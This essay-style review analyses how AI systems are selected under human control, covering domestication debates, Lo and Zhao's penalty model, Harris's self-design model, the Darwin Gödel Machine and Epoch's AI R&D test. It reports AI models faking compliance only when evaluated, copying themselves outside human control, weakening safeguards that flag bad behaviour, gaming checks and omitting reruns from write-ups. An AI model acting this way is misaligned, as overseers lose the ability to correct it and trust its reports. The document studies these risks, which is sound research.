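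Although people choose which AI systems to use, Hendrycks argues that their choices are "often highly constrained, despite the nominal power formally assigned to them". Managers pick whatever keeps their company competitive, so he sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection, in which humans choose, from natural selection. If he is right, human control over the selection of AI is largely formal, because safety reasons would rarely change the outcome.

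Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least prevent them from breeding. Selfishness tends to evolve under blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses. They argue that Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

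Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems pass the test, because humans decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would be feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

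Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safe flights, regulators impose standards and a disaster can ruin a company. They see a similar trend in nuclear power. This is a good answer to the claim that competition always favours dangerous products, but it depends on buyers and regulators caring about safety and being able to recognise it. Passengers can avoid an airline whose planes crash without understanding engines, but someone who relies on an AI adviser may never find out that its advice was slanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

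They also state that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems for killing, as people have bred dogs for fighting, and those systems would still be domesticated. The term means that people control which systems reproduce, even if they choose badly or fail to foresee the results.

### Breeders, ecosystems and many selectors

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. An early example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory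 and processing time. It has produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, though its programs remain confined to the experiment. The two sides disagree about newer systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a set of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry counts it as breeding because humans chose the tests.

Müller and colleagues want to keep AI in the breeder scenario. They recommend centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They want complete control because partial control can make matters worse. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if a safety test removed the models that showed a dangerous trait during testing but missed those that showed it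 only outside tests, the models left to copy would include the ones best at passing the test.

They also doubt that farm animals are a good guide. Breeders mostly selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which did not make the animals better at escaping. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system evade its controllers. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers have grown far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill does not automatically bring a drive to dominate. It is less reassuring about control, because a chess program can only play chess, whereas a model that is good at programming and hacking has skills that would help it copy itself.

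In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Many AI systems are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Selection also happens at several stages. A developer may favour docile models, but a social media platform may then pick the most engaging one, and a criminal may pick the one best at getting past filters.

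Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people created medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, each choosing for their own purposes. He adds that selectors with different aims should pull AI in different directions, making it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

This works for traits about which the selectors disagree. Some people wanted large dogs and others wanted small ones, and they got both. But if nearly every user enjoys being agreed with, a million users choosing independently will still favor models that agree with them. Having many breeders also doesn't show that anyone could have refused the overall result. A developer can withhold a model before release. Once the developer has published the weights, each user can decline to copy or modify the model, but nobody can decline on behalf of all the others.

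### Breeding without a goal

Charles Darwin described two ways in which humans change a breed. In *Unconscious Selection*, a passage of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he writes that an eminent breeder who selects methodically has "a distinct object in view", namely a new strain better than any other in the country. But a man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best ones, without meaning to alter the breed. Darwin called this unconscious selection, although the owner knows he is choosing his dogs. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of a later book on domestication, Darwin added that unconscious selection "slowly works great changes".

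In both cases humans decide which animals reproduce, but the change in the breed tracks their reasons only under methodical selection. A breeder who aims at a lighter dog and then learns that lighter dogs go lame can change the aim, and the breed will change accordingly. Suppose instead that every owner of pointers slightly prefers the heavier pups. Each choice responds to the owner's reasons, and the breed grows heavier over the generations. If the weight begins to damage the dogs' joints, there is a strong reason against the change, but nobody set out to make the dogs heavier, so there is no plan to revise, and an owner who notices the problem can change only their own kennel.

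Methodical selection gives breeders less control than its name suggests, because it covers only the traits they have in mind, and other traits may come along with them. It is also difficult: Darwin wrote that it takes years of patience and an eye for very slight differences, and that celebrated breeders had shown him animals that all looked alike to him while explaining which they would mate and why. There is no sharp line between methodical and unconscious selection, so whether the tracking condition is met will often be a matter of degree.

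Much of the selection of AI models seems unconscious in Darwin's sense. Users choose the assistant they like best, and its developer trains the next version partly on their ratings. If people rate agreement highly, the models may become more flattering with each version, even though no user wanted flattery and no engineer intended it. Such models are fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. Boudry himself says that past breeders often made their decisions unconsciously. He may well be right, in his reply to Müller and colleagues, that AI does not evolve blindly, but the outcome can still fail to track anyone's reasons for or against it.

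Unconscious selection becomes methodical when a developer notices the flattery, measures it and rejects models that show too much of it. Whether selection tracks our reasons about a trait therefore depends partly on whether someone with the power to change the outcome is looking for that trait.

Boudry also discusses people who deliberately select AI for harmful ends, and compares them to tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that human intentions, rather than blind evolution, explain these harms. A company that deliberately breeds an addictive assistant is selecting methodically, but on Veluwenkamp's view tracking still fails because the selection does not respond to the reasons against harming users.

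### Selecting on outward behaviour

In July 2026, PNAS published a short letter by Boudry together with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because the evaluation of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". In biology, the phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Evaluators who work this way see what a model does in their tests without understanding the mechanism that produces it, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

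Testing can miss rare but disastrous failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses, at random. A company that tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then use the model a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day on average. The company might have rejected the model had it known, but its test was too small to reliably detect the failure. The problem is worse if the failure occurs only in situations that the testers never thought to create.

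Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that selection on outward behaviour is probably unavoidable and "not without risk". He points out that nearly all breeding worked this way until recently, since farmers selected plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This history shows that breeding can produce useful results without an understanding of the mechanism, but also that it can go wrong. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A fault in a popular AI model could do more widespread harm than one in a potato variety, because the model may run in millions of places before anyone finds the fault.

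The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues write that AI systems that deceive gain leverage over humans, especially if they can also act on their own, and that this could help them replicate. Boudry denies that today's language models deceive for their own benefit. He argues that a deceiver in biology gains something by deceiving, whereas a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks the model only imitates human deception in its training data.

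Even if Boudry is right, test results can mislead selectors about what a model has learned. This happened with the program that sorted wolves from huskies by the snow, which had no intention of deceiving anyone. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what its developers intend, as evidence that domestication is working. The scores do show that developers are selecting for something, but they are a proxy. Selectors need to check how well the scores predict behaviour outside the tests before concluding that selection has acted on honesty itself.

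Müller and colleagues address how near the danger is by citing experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit instruction, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They claim that these abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution produced them. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that heavy precaution also does harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power, for example, for many deaths from air pollution. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

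### Thresholds and records of descent

A ban of this kind needs a test for when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second letter to PNAS that July, find the contrast between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. They would have regulators assess five properties of an AI system, including the software around the model:

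- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without human help;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models;
- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, rented computers or robots.

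Developers of powerful agents would also record which earlier agents each variant descends from. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would use tests specified in advance to check whether shutdown works in unfamiliar conditions.

Revocable variants would make a refusal last longer, provided the computers running them check the signatures. Shutdown tests would show whether a decision to stop takes effect. A record of descent would help an investigator find out who approved each change, but it would not establish that the person understood the change. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they propose are prohibitions, such as no unsupervised self-deployment, and required safeguards, such as running agents in an isolated environment. They do not say how much of each property is too much. Sales and user engagement already influence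 which commercial models survive, so the presence of selection pressure alone would not distinguish dangerous systems from the rest.

### Would a central facility satisfy both conditions?

A central authority would have one clear advantage over a market of separate companies. In principle, it could turn unconscious selection into methodical selection by looking at the whole population of models, noticing when a trait nobody had chosen was spreading, and refusing to let it spread further.

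Reproduction is harder to control for AI than for robots. Making a robot requires printers, motors and an assembly line, which a centre can guard, but anyone with a model's file and suitable hardware can copy the model. Complete control would require the authority to keep every capable model from leaking, or to control the computers on which models run. The authority would also face the pressures that Hendrycks describes, since governments and companies that feared falling behind would press it to approve their models. As with a company's release board, judging whether its decisions track reasons would require asking how often it would approve an unsound model.

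Eiben and colleagues left open whether the tracing condition can be met. They note that humans design the robots' genetic code and the rules by which it mutates, but doubt how far those humans can be responsible for what emerges several generations later. The director of the centre does not know, and may be unable to find out, the range of possible results of an open-ended evolutionary process, and so lacks the understanding that tracing requires. One might argue that the director must still answer for the result, having knowingly relied on a random process, like a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. But that person knows both possible results and has accepted each in advance. The director may well be to blame for recklessly starting something nobody could understand, much as the drunk driver is to blame for drinking, but would not have meaningful control over it.

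The centre could come closer to satisfying the condition by limiting how much evolution happens between inspections. If staff examined each generation before allowing the next, one person could know what the tests had found, what they had left out and where the new robots would work, and could answer for releasing them. Eiben and colleagues note that staff could also inspect a new specification and destroy it before the machines build the robot. With these limits, the technology would lose much of its appeal, since Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to be most useful in places such as deep mines and other planets, where the robots would develop on the job without direct human oversight.

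## Two mathematical models of AI selection under human control

Boudry and his critics disagree about whether humans will keep control of AI reproduction. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe which traits spread in breeder scenarios, where humans do keep control. In one, by the financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao at MIT, humans penalise AIs that fail an evaluation. In the other, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris at University College London, AIs design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power the successors get. In both models, humans can hold all the formal power over reproduction and still end up with AIs that are good at deceiving them.

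### Four responses to a penalty

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI systems as a population that reproduces once in every cycle of training and deployment. An AI has "offspring" when the revenue and attention it earns lead to further copies in the next cycle, whether or not it wants to reproduce. Some AIs use part of their resources to provide a service to humans, which leaves less for copying. Humans evaluate the AIs and penalize any that they classify as providing no service by reducing their offspring, for instance by limiting deployment or withholding computing power. The penalty is the fraction of offspring removed, so a penalty of 0.3 removes 30% of an AI's offspring and a penalty of 1 removes them all.

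If the evaluation were perfect and AIs could not evade it, a modest penalty would be enough. An AI that gives up 10% of its offspring to provide the service would do better than one that provides nothing if the penalty exceeded 10%.

Lo and Zhao then allow for mistakes and evasion. They distinguish four types of AI, each of which passes its type on to its copies. In the table, *p* is the penalty, *e* is the probability that the evaluators misclassify an AI, and *c*, *d* and *x* are the shares of offspring lost to compliance, display and escape. The last column compares each type's offspring with those of an unpenalised self-directed AI.

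| Type | Behaviour | Relative offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Provides no service | 1 − (1 − *e*)*p* |
| Compliant | Provides the service | (1 − *c*)(1 − *ep*) |
| Display | Provides no service but appears to | 1 − *d* |
| Escape | Copies itself outside the channels humans control | 1 − *x* |

Suppose, for example, that humans want AIs to admit when they are unsure, even though AIs that do so lose some users. A compliant AI admits it everywhere, while a display AI does so only where evaluators are looking. An escape AI spreads on computers that the evaluators cannot reach. The evaluators catch a self-directed AI with probability 1 − *e* and wrongly penalise a compliant one with probability *e*. They never penalise display or escape AIs.

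The type with the most offspring eventually dominates. Compliance beats self-direction if (1 − *c*)(1 − *ep*) is greater than 1 − (1 − *e*)*p*. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives a lower bound on the penalty:

*p* > *c* / (1 − 2*e* + *ce*)

Compliance beats display if (1 − *c*)(1 − *ep*) is greater than 1 − *d*, and the condition for escape is the same with *x* in place of *d*. Together these give an upper bound, in which *d* stands for the cheaper of the two evasions:

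*p* < (*d* − *c*) / (*e*(1 − *c*))

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, and the error rate is 0.10. Compliance then wins only if the penalty lies between about 0.123 and 0.556. They compare three penalties:

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
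| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

A weak penalty fails because AIs lose less by ignoring it than by complying, and a harsh one fails because part of it falls on compliant AIs by mistake. At a penalty of 0.9, compliant AIs lose 9% of their offspring to these mistakes on top of the 10% they lose to the service, while display AIs lose only 15%, from faking. This advantage is small enough that display AIs would need about 19 cycles to double their numbers relative to compliant ones, which gives humans some time to notice.

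### How accurate the evaluation must be

Lo and Zhao work through only one error rate. The next table is a separate calculation that applies their formulas to other error rates, with the same three costs.

| Error rate | Penalties at which compliance wins | Winner at a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Above about 0.11 | Compliant |
| 0.10 | About 0.12 to 0.56 | Compliant |
| 0.20 | About 0.16 to 0.28 | Display |
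| 0.30 | None | Display |

The range disappears at an error rate of about 0.27. At an error rate of 0.30, self-directed AIs win if the penalty is below about 0.21 and display AIs win if it is higher, so humans cannot get the service at any penalty.

In every row of the last column, humans have the same power to penalise and the same reasons for wanting the service. That power establishes only that someone could have refused. Tracking requires the surviving trait to follow humans' reasons, and whether it does depends on how well the evaluators can tell the types apart.

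The model also shows a limit of testing tracking by approval rates. A board's past accuracy is weak evidence that it will go on tracking if its own decisions affect which models it sees next. The imaginary Board B, which approved 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones, has an error rate of 0.10 and imposes a penalty of 1 when it refuses a model outright. With Lo and Zhao's costs, compliant AIs then have a relative offspring of 0.81 and display AIs 0.85. Board B distinguishes well between sound and unsound models in any one batch, but over many cycles its decisions would fill the market with models that can fool it, and its approval rates would then get much worse.

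This result depends heavily on the assumption that display always succeeds. If evaluators instead penalised display AIs as often as they wrongly penalise compliant ones, display would lose at every penalty, because it costs more than compliance and would no longer give any extra protection. Escape would also lose at the costs in the example, and compliance would win at any penalty above about 0.123. So evaluators who sometimes catch display AIs are in a much better position than the model suggests.

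The example favours humans, however, because it assumes that an AI gives up more by faking the service than by providing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might give up less than one that always behaves well. If AIs gave up less by faking than by complying, no penalty would make compliance win, even if evaluators never misclassified a compliant or self-directed AI.

The assumption that types are heritable also matters, because a developer who discovers that a model behaves well only in tests can retrain it without waiting for its lineage to die out. But Lo and Zhao point out that more capable systems might anticipate the selection pressure and deliberately adapt to it, which their model leaves out. They regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of the parameters.

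### After the restrictions end

Lo and Zhao ask what happens if the penalty works, compliant AIs take over, and humans later stop restricting reproduction. If people go on supporting all AIs equally, whether or not they provide the service, then providing it only reduces an AI's number of offspring. If the reduction is 5%, fully aligned AIs, which always provide the service, have 95% as many offspring per cycle as self-directed ones. Over 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao take as one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed AIs falls to 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 0.077, of its starting value. A starting ratio of 99 to 1 would fall to less than 8 to 1 after one human generation, and aligned AIs would be in the minority after two.

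The decline is slower if humans continue to favour aligned AIs in some other way, such as by restoring them first after a technical failure. In three simulated cases of this kind, AIs still acted in humans' interest at least 87% of the time on average during the first 50 cycles. The share gradually fell towards levels between 20% and 48%, typically taking between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close. An inspection soon after the restrictions ended could therefore be misleadingly reassuring. If display had won under the penalty, there would be no decline, because the AIs would have been self-directed all along.

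Lo and Zhao also consider whether humans would keep the ability to impose a penalty. In an appendix, they assume that the strongest available penalty is proportional to the share of people who maintain skills that do not depend on AI. Maintaining these skills reduces a person's number of offspring and helps only when AI fails. If the reduction is 30% and AI fails in one human generation out of ten, natural selection favours maintaining the skills only a third of the time, and the strongest available penalty falls to a third of its maximum. This is hard to take literally because it relies on differences in human birth rates. But a company deciding whether to pay staff who can check a model without another model's help faces a similar incentive, and the case for paying them weakens as AI seems more reliable.

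### AIs that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's four types are fixed in advance, and humans influence only how common each becomes. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) lets the AIs produce new designs. Each AI proposes successors, which may have little in common with it, and its fitness is the amount of computing power humans decide to give them. Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier design. Humans can withhold computing power from any branch, but they do not choose which new designs appear.

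Selection in this model does not necessarily improve anything. Suppose each AI designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Humans can stop funding this line of AIs, but they have no better design to fund instead. Being able to refuse a design gives humans little influence over a trait unless someone offers them an alternative.

Harris therefore adds a condition he calls locking. Every AI must have at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Good designs then remain available even if most new ones are worse. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the average fitness of the population approaches the highest value that designs in the tree reach or come arbitrarily close to.

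It therefore matters what humans reward. Harris considers a case in which an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that neither trait helps or hinders the other. In an invented example, capability earns up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 3, so an AI can reach the maximum total of 13 only by having the most of both. Since the average total approaches 13, the average for each part must also approach its maximum. A fully capable, honest AI earns 10 units, while an equally capable deceiver earns 13. If the two lineages start out equal in size and keep these traits, deceivers will outnumber honest AIs by almost 14 to 1 after ten generations.

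In Harris's model, deception spreads even though humans reward capability correctly and generously. Deception also has no drawback for the AI, whereas display does in Lo and Zhao's model. If skill at deception used up resources that an AI needed for its real work, an honest AI might have the highest total, and Harris's result would not follow. He also leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of different designs, and any response by the AIs to how humans behave.

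There is some experimental evidence that agents become more deceptive when deception helps them win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports on language-model agents that refined their strategies over successive generations to win. When the rules allowed deception, an agent based on the Chinese model Qwen raised its win rate from 12% to 56%, and its deception increased in density and intensity. The agents came to behave in much the same way when the rules did not mention deception. The experiment supports Harris's assumption that deception can be rewarded, but it does not test his theorem, because the agents were revising their strategies rather than designing new AIs.

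### Replacing human judgement with objective criteria

Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of on human judgement. If human judgement doesn't affect an AI's fitness, skill at deceiving humans no longer increases that fitness. He acknowledges that AIs might still exploit flaws in the task, a familiar problem with benchmarks.

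This need not mean giving up human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow control at a distance, so the selection could track the reasons of the people who design the test. But an automatic test responds only to the reasons its designers built in. If they did not think of flattery, the strongest reason against a flattering model will not affect its score, whereas a human judge might notice the flattery and object. Harris's advice seems best suited to traits that a test can measure directly, such as whether a program runs correctly. It is less helpful for honesty in conversation, where the best evidence may be someone's judgement.

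Another of Harris's results shows how much the outcome depends on the selection criterion. If the average usefulness of AIs at each fitness level changes smoothly with fitness and stays within fixed limits, then under locking and bounded fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average for AIs at the top level. If top scorers are less useful than middling ones, successful selection will make the population less useful. The result also gives no protection where a single bad AI could cause a catastrophe, since the harm from even a tiny remaining share of such AIs could outweigh the usefulness of the rest.

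### Stronger selection and better evaluation

People who worry that they are losing control of AI may want to select models more strictly. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a simulation to compare this with improving the evaluation. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief affects both the model's score on an alignment test and its real value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores have more descendants.

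In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between a belief's effect on the score and its real value. With no correlation, about 35% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, and with perfect correlation, none were. Changing how strongly scores affected reproduction had little effect on the deceptive share, which stayed between 19% and 21%. In a more complex version, evaluators who improved over time reduced deception. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving the evaluators, lowered the models' real value. The simulation is abstract, and its beliefs are only pairs of numbers, but as in the penalty model, strictness was a poor substitute for accuracy.

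Searching harder for good models does not help either if the evaluation has the wrong target. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to the penalty paper, an AI generates several variants of itself in each generation and keeps the one closest to the evaluator's target. If the target is wrong, the AI settles on the wrong behaviour, approaching it at the same long-run rate as it would have approached the right one. Generating more variants gets it there sooner. Its measured performance improves throughout, so the selectors cannot tell from rising scores whether selection is tracking their reasons.

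Neither the penalty model nor Harris's model includes the tracing condition. In each, humanity is a single selector that sets a penalty or allocates computing power, and the equations are the same whether or not anyone understands the evaluation or expects to be held responsible for it.

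## Selection by benchmark and by research agents

Humans do the selecting in both of these models, but in practice developers can hand much of it to machines. People set the goal, and a program or an AI agent then decides which variants to develop further. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a well-documented example, a fixed formula picks which coding agents produce new variants. AI companies have delegated less, but their agents now run experiments and write up results that people use to decide what to train.

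### How the Darwin Gödel Machine selects

The title of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) refers to the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests.

Each coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed, and only the software around it evolves, such as its tools and the way it organises its work. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats five steps:

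1. A formula picks parents from the archive.
2. A separate language model studies the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts tasks from a benchmark. This is either SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real Python software, or Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.
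5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

About half the children in the SWE-bench experiment could still edit code. The system keeps such a child even if it scores worse than its parent, so selection for skill happens mainly in the choice of parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight *w*:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

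Here *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has not yet used much. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the system picks the stronger agent about twice as often. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one.

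After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gained a tool for replacing part of a file without overwriting the rest, and began making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

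| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping weaker agents seems to have helped. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two that scored worse than their parents, and a supervisor who rejected every drop in score would have ended that line. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so the evidence from that benchmark is limited. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

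### Does choosing the benchmark control each choice of parent?

Arguably, it does. The researchers chose the tests, wrote the formula and knowingly accepted that it would pick parents partly at random. Boudry calls this breeding, although Müller and colleagues think it is edging towards an ecosystem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for control at a distance, which supports Boudry's view. If a commander can control an attack through procedures that confine the weapon, researchers can presumably control the choice of a parent through a formula that sets the odds. If an agent had scored worse, its odds of being chosen would have been lower, as the researchers intended.

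Some evidence also suggests that selection acted on coding skill rather than on quirks of the benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent, although the system had never tested it on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the original agent's 20%.

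One can object that choosing a benchmark controls only what the benchmark measures. Article 36 criticized the British minister's promise on similar grounds, arguing that a human who only sets a weapon's parameters has not judged any particular attack. If two agents have the same score and the same number of children, the formula gives them equal odds of being chosen, even if one has acquired a security flaw. Anyone who examined both would have a strong reason to prefer the one without the flaw, but this reason cannot affect the choice unless someone intervenes from outside the loop.

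Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a score might introduce vulnerabilities, and that if the benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could worsen the agents' misalignment with each generation. In a separate experiment that rewarded agents for fixing a particular fault, one variant earned a perfect score by satisfying the check without fixing the fault. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that the tasks and scoring in an AI evaluation must capture what the evaluator intends and be hard to game. This matters even more when scores determine which agents reproduce, because agents that exploit a loophole in the scoring can then spread through the population.

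The choice of parents tracked the researchers' reasons about coding skill fairly well, but the formula did not account for their reasons about security or readable code. The researchers could partly make up for this because they monitored the agents' performance and code, ran them in sealed environments with time limits, and kept a record of descent that allowed them to undo changes. They could act on a reason the formula left out if they noticed that it applied, but no human approved the individual changes as they happened.

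The tracing condition is easier to meet here than in the centre for evolving robots. The researchers understood the formula and the tests, and 80 rounds produce few enough agents for people to examine. They expect this to become harder, because repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for humans to follow. They suggest exploring options such as a part of the system that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

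Later systems have automated more of the process. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides evolution by measuring whole lineages of agents instead of single agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. A person who understood that procedure at the start might not understand the one in use a hundred rounds later.

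### Research agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the coding agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. They still needed help with long tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

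In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures may overstate how fast the agents' abilities grew.

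Success also varied by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Monitoring matters most for control because it is how people learn of a reason to stop a run. A success rate of 79% does not show how many problems the agents miss. If 10 of every 100 checks concerned a faulty run, an agent that always reported a healthy run would be right 90% of the time and miss every fault. To judge whether training decisions track the state of the runs, one would need to know the success rate for faulty runs alone and whether the monitoring itself is sound. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI disclosed, in an incident report of 20 October, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging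 problematic AI behaviour.

### Write-ups that overstated their results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Without internet access, each model had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared their methods with one recently published by human researchers, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published method.

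On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the scope of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Their working notes showed that they recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some measurements, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models explained the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work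 behind them. Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just inconsistent.

Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and its write-up did not mention the source.

These are early results from a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been fast. But GPT-5.6 Sol also caused problems for another evaluator, METR (2026), whose measurement of how well it handled software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating.

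### Choosing from the write-ups

Suppose a manager chooses from write-ups like these to decide which training methods a company will use in its next model. The manager reads carefully, wants the method that works best, and can reject any proposal.

In an invented example, method A improves a model's score by one point and method B does nothing. Each run's score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs each method once and reports the results, B looks better than A about 24% of the time. If the agent instead runs B ten times and reports only the best score, while still running A once, B looks better about 68% of the time, so a manager who relies on the report would usually choose the useless method.

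The manager still has full authority and might reject many proposals. But the choice now depends more on how often an agent repeated an experiment than on whether the method works. Like the program that sorted wolves from huskies by the snow, the manager responds to something that only sometimes goes with the desired trait. An agent can cause this without intending to deceive, just by leaving out the number of runs.

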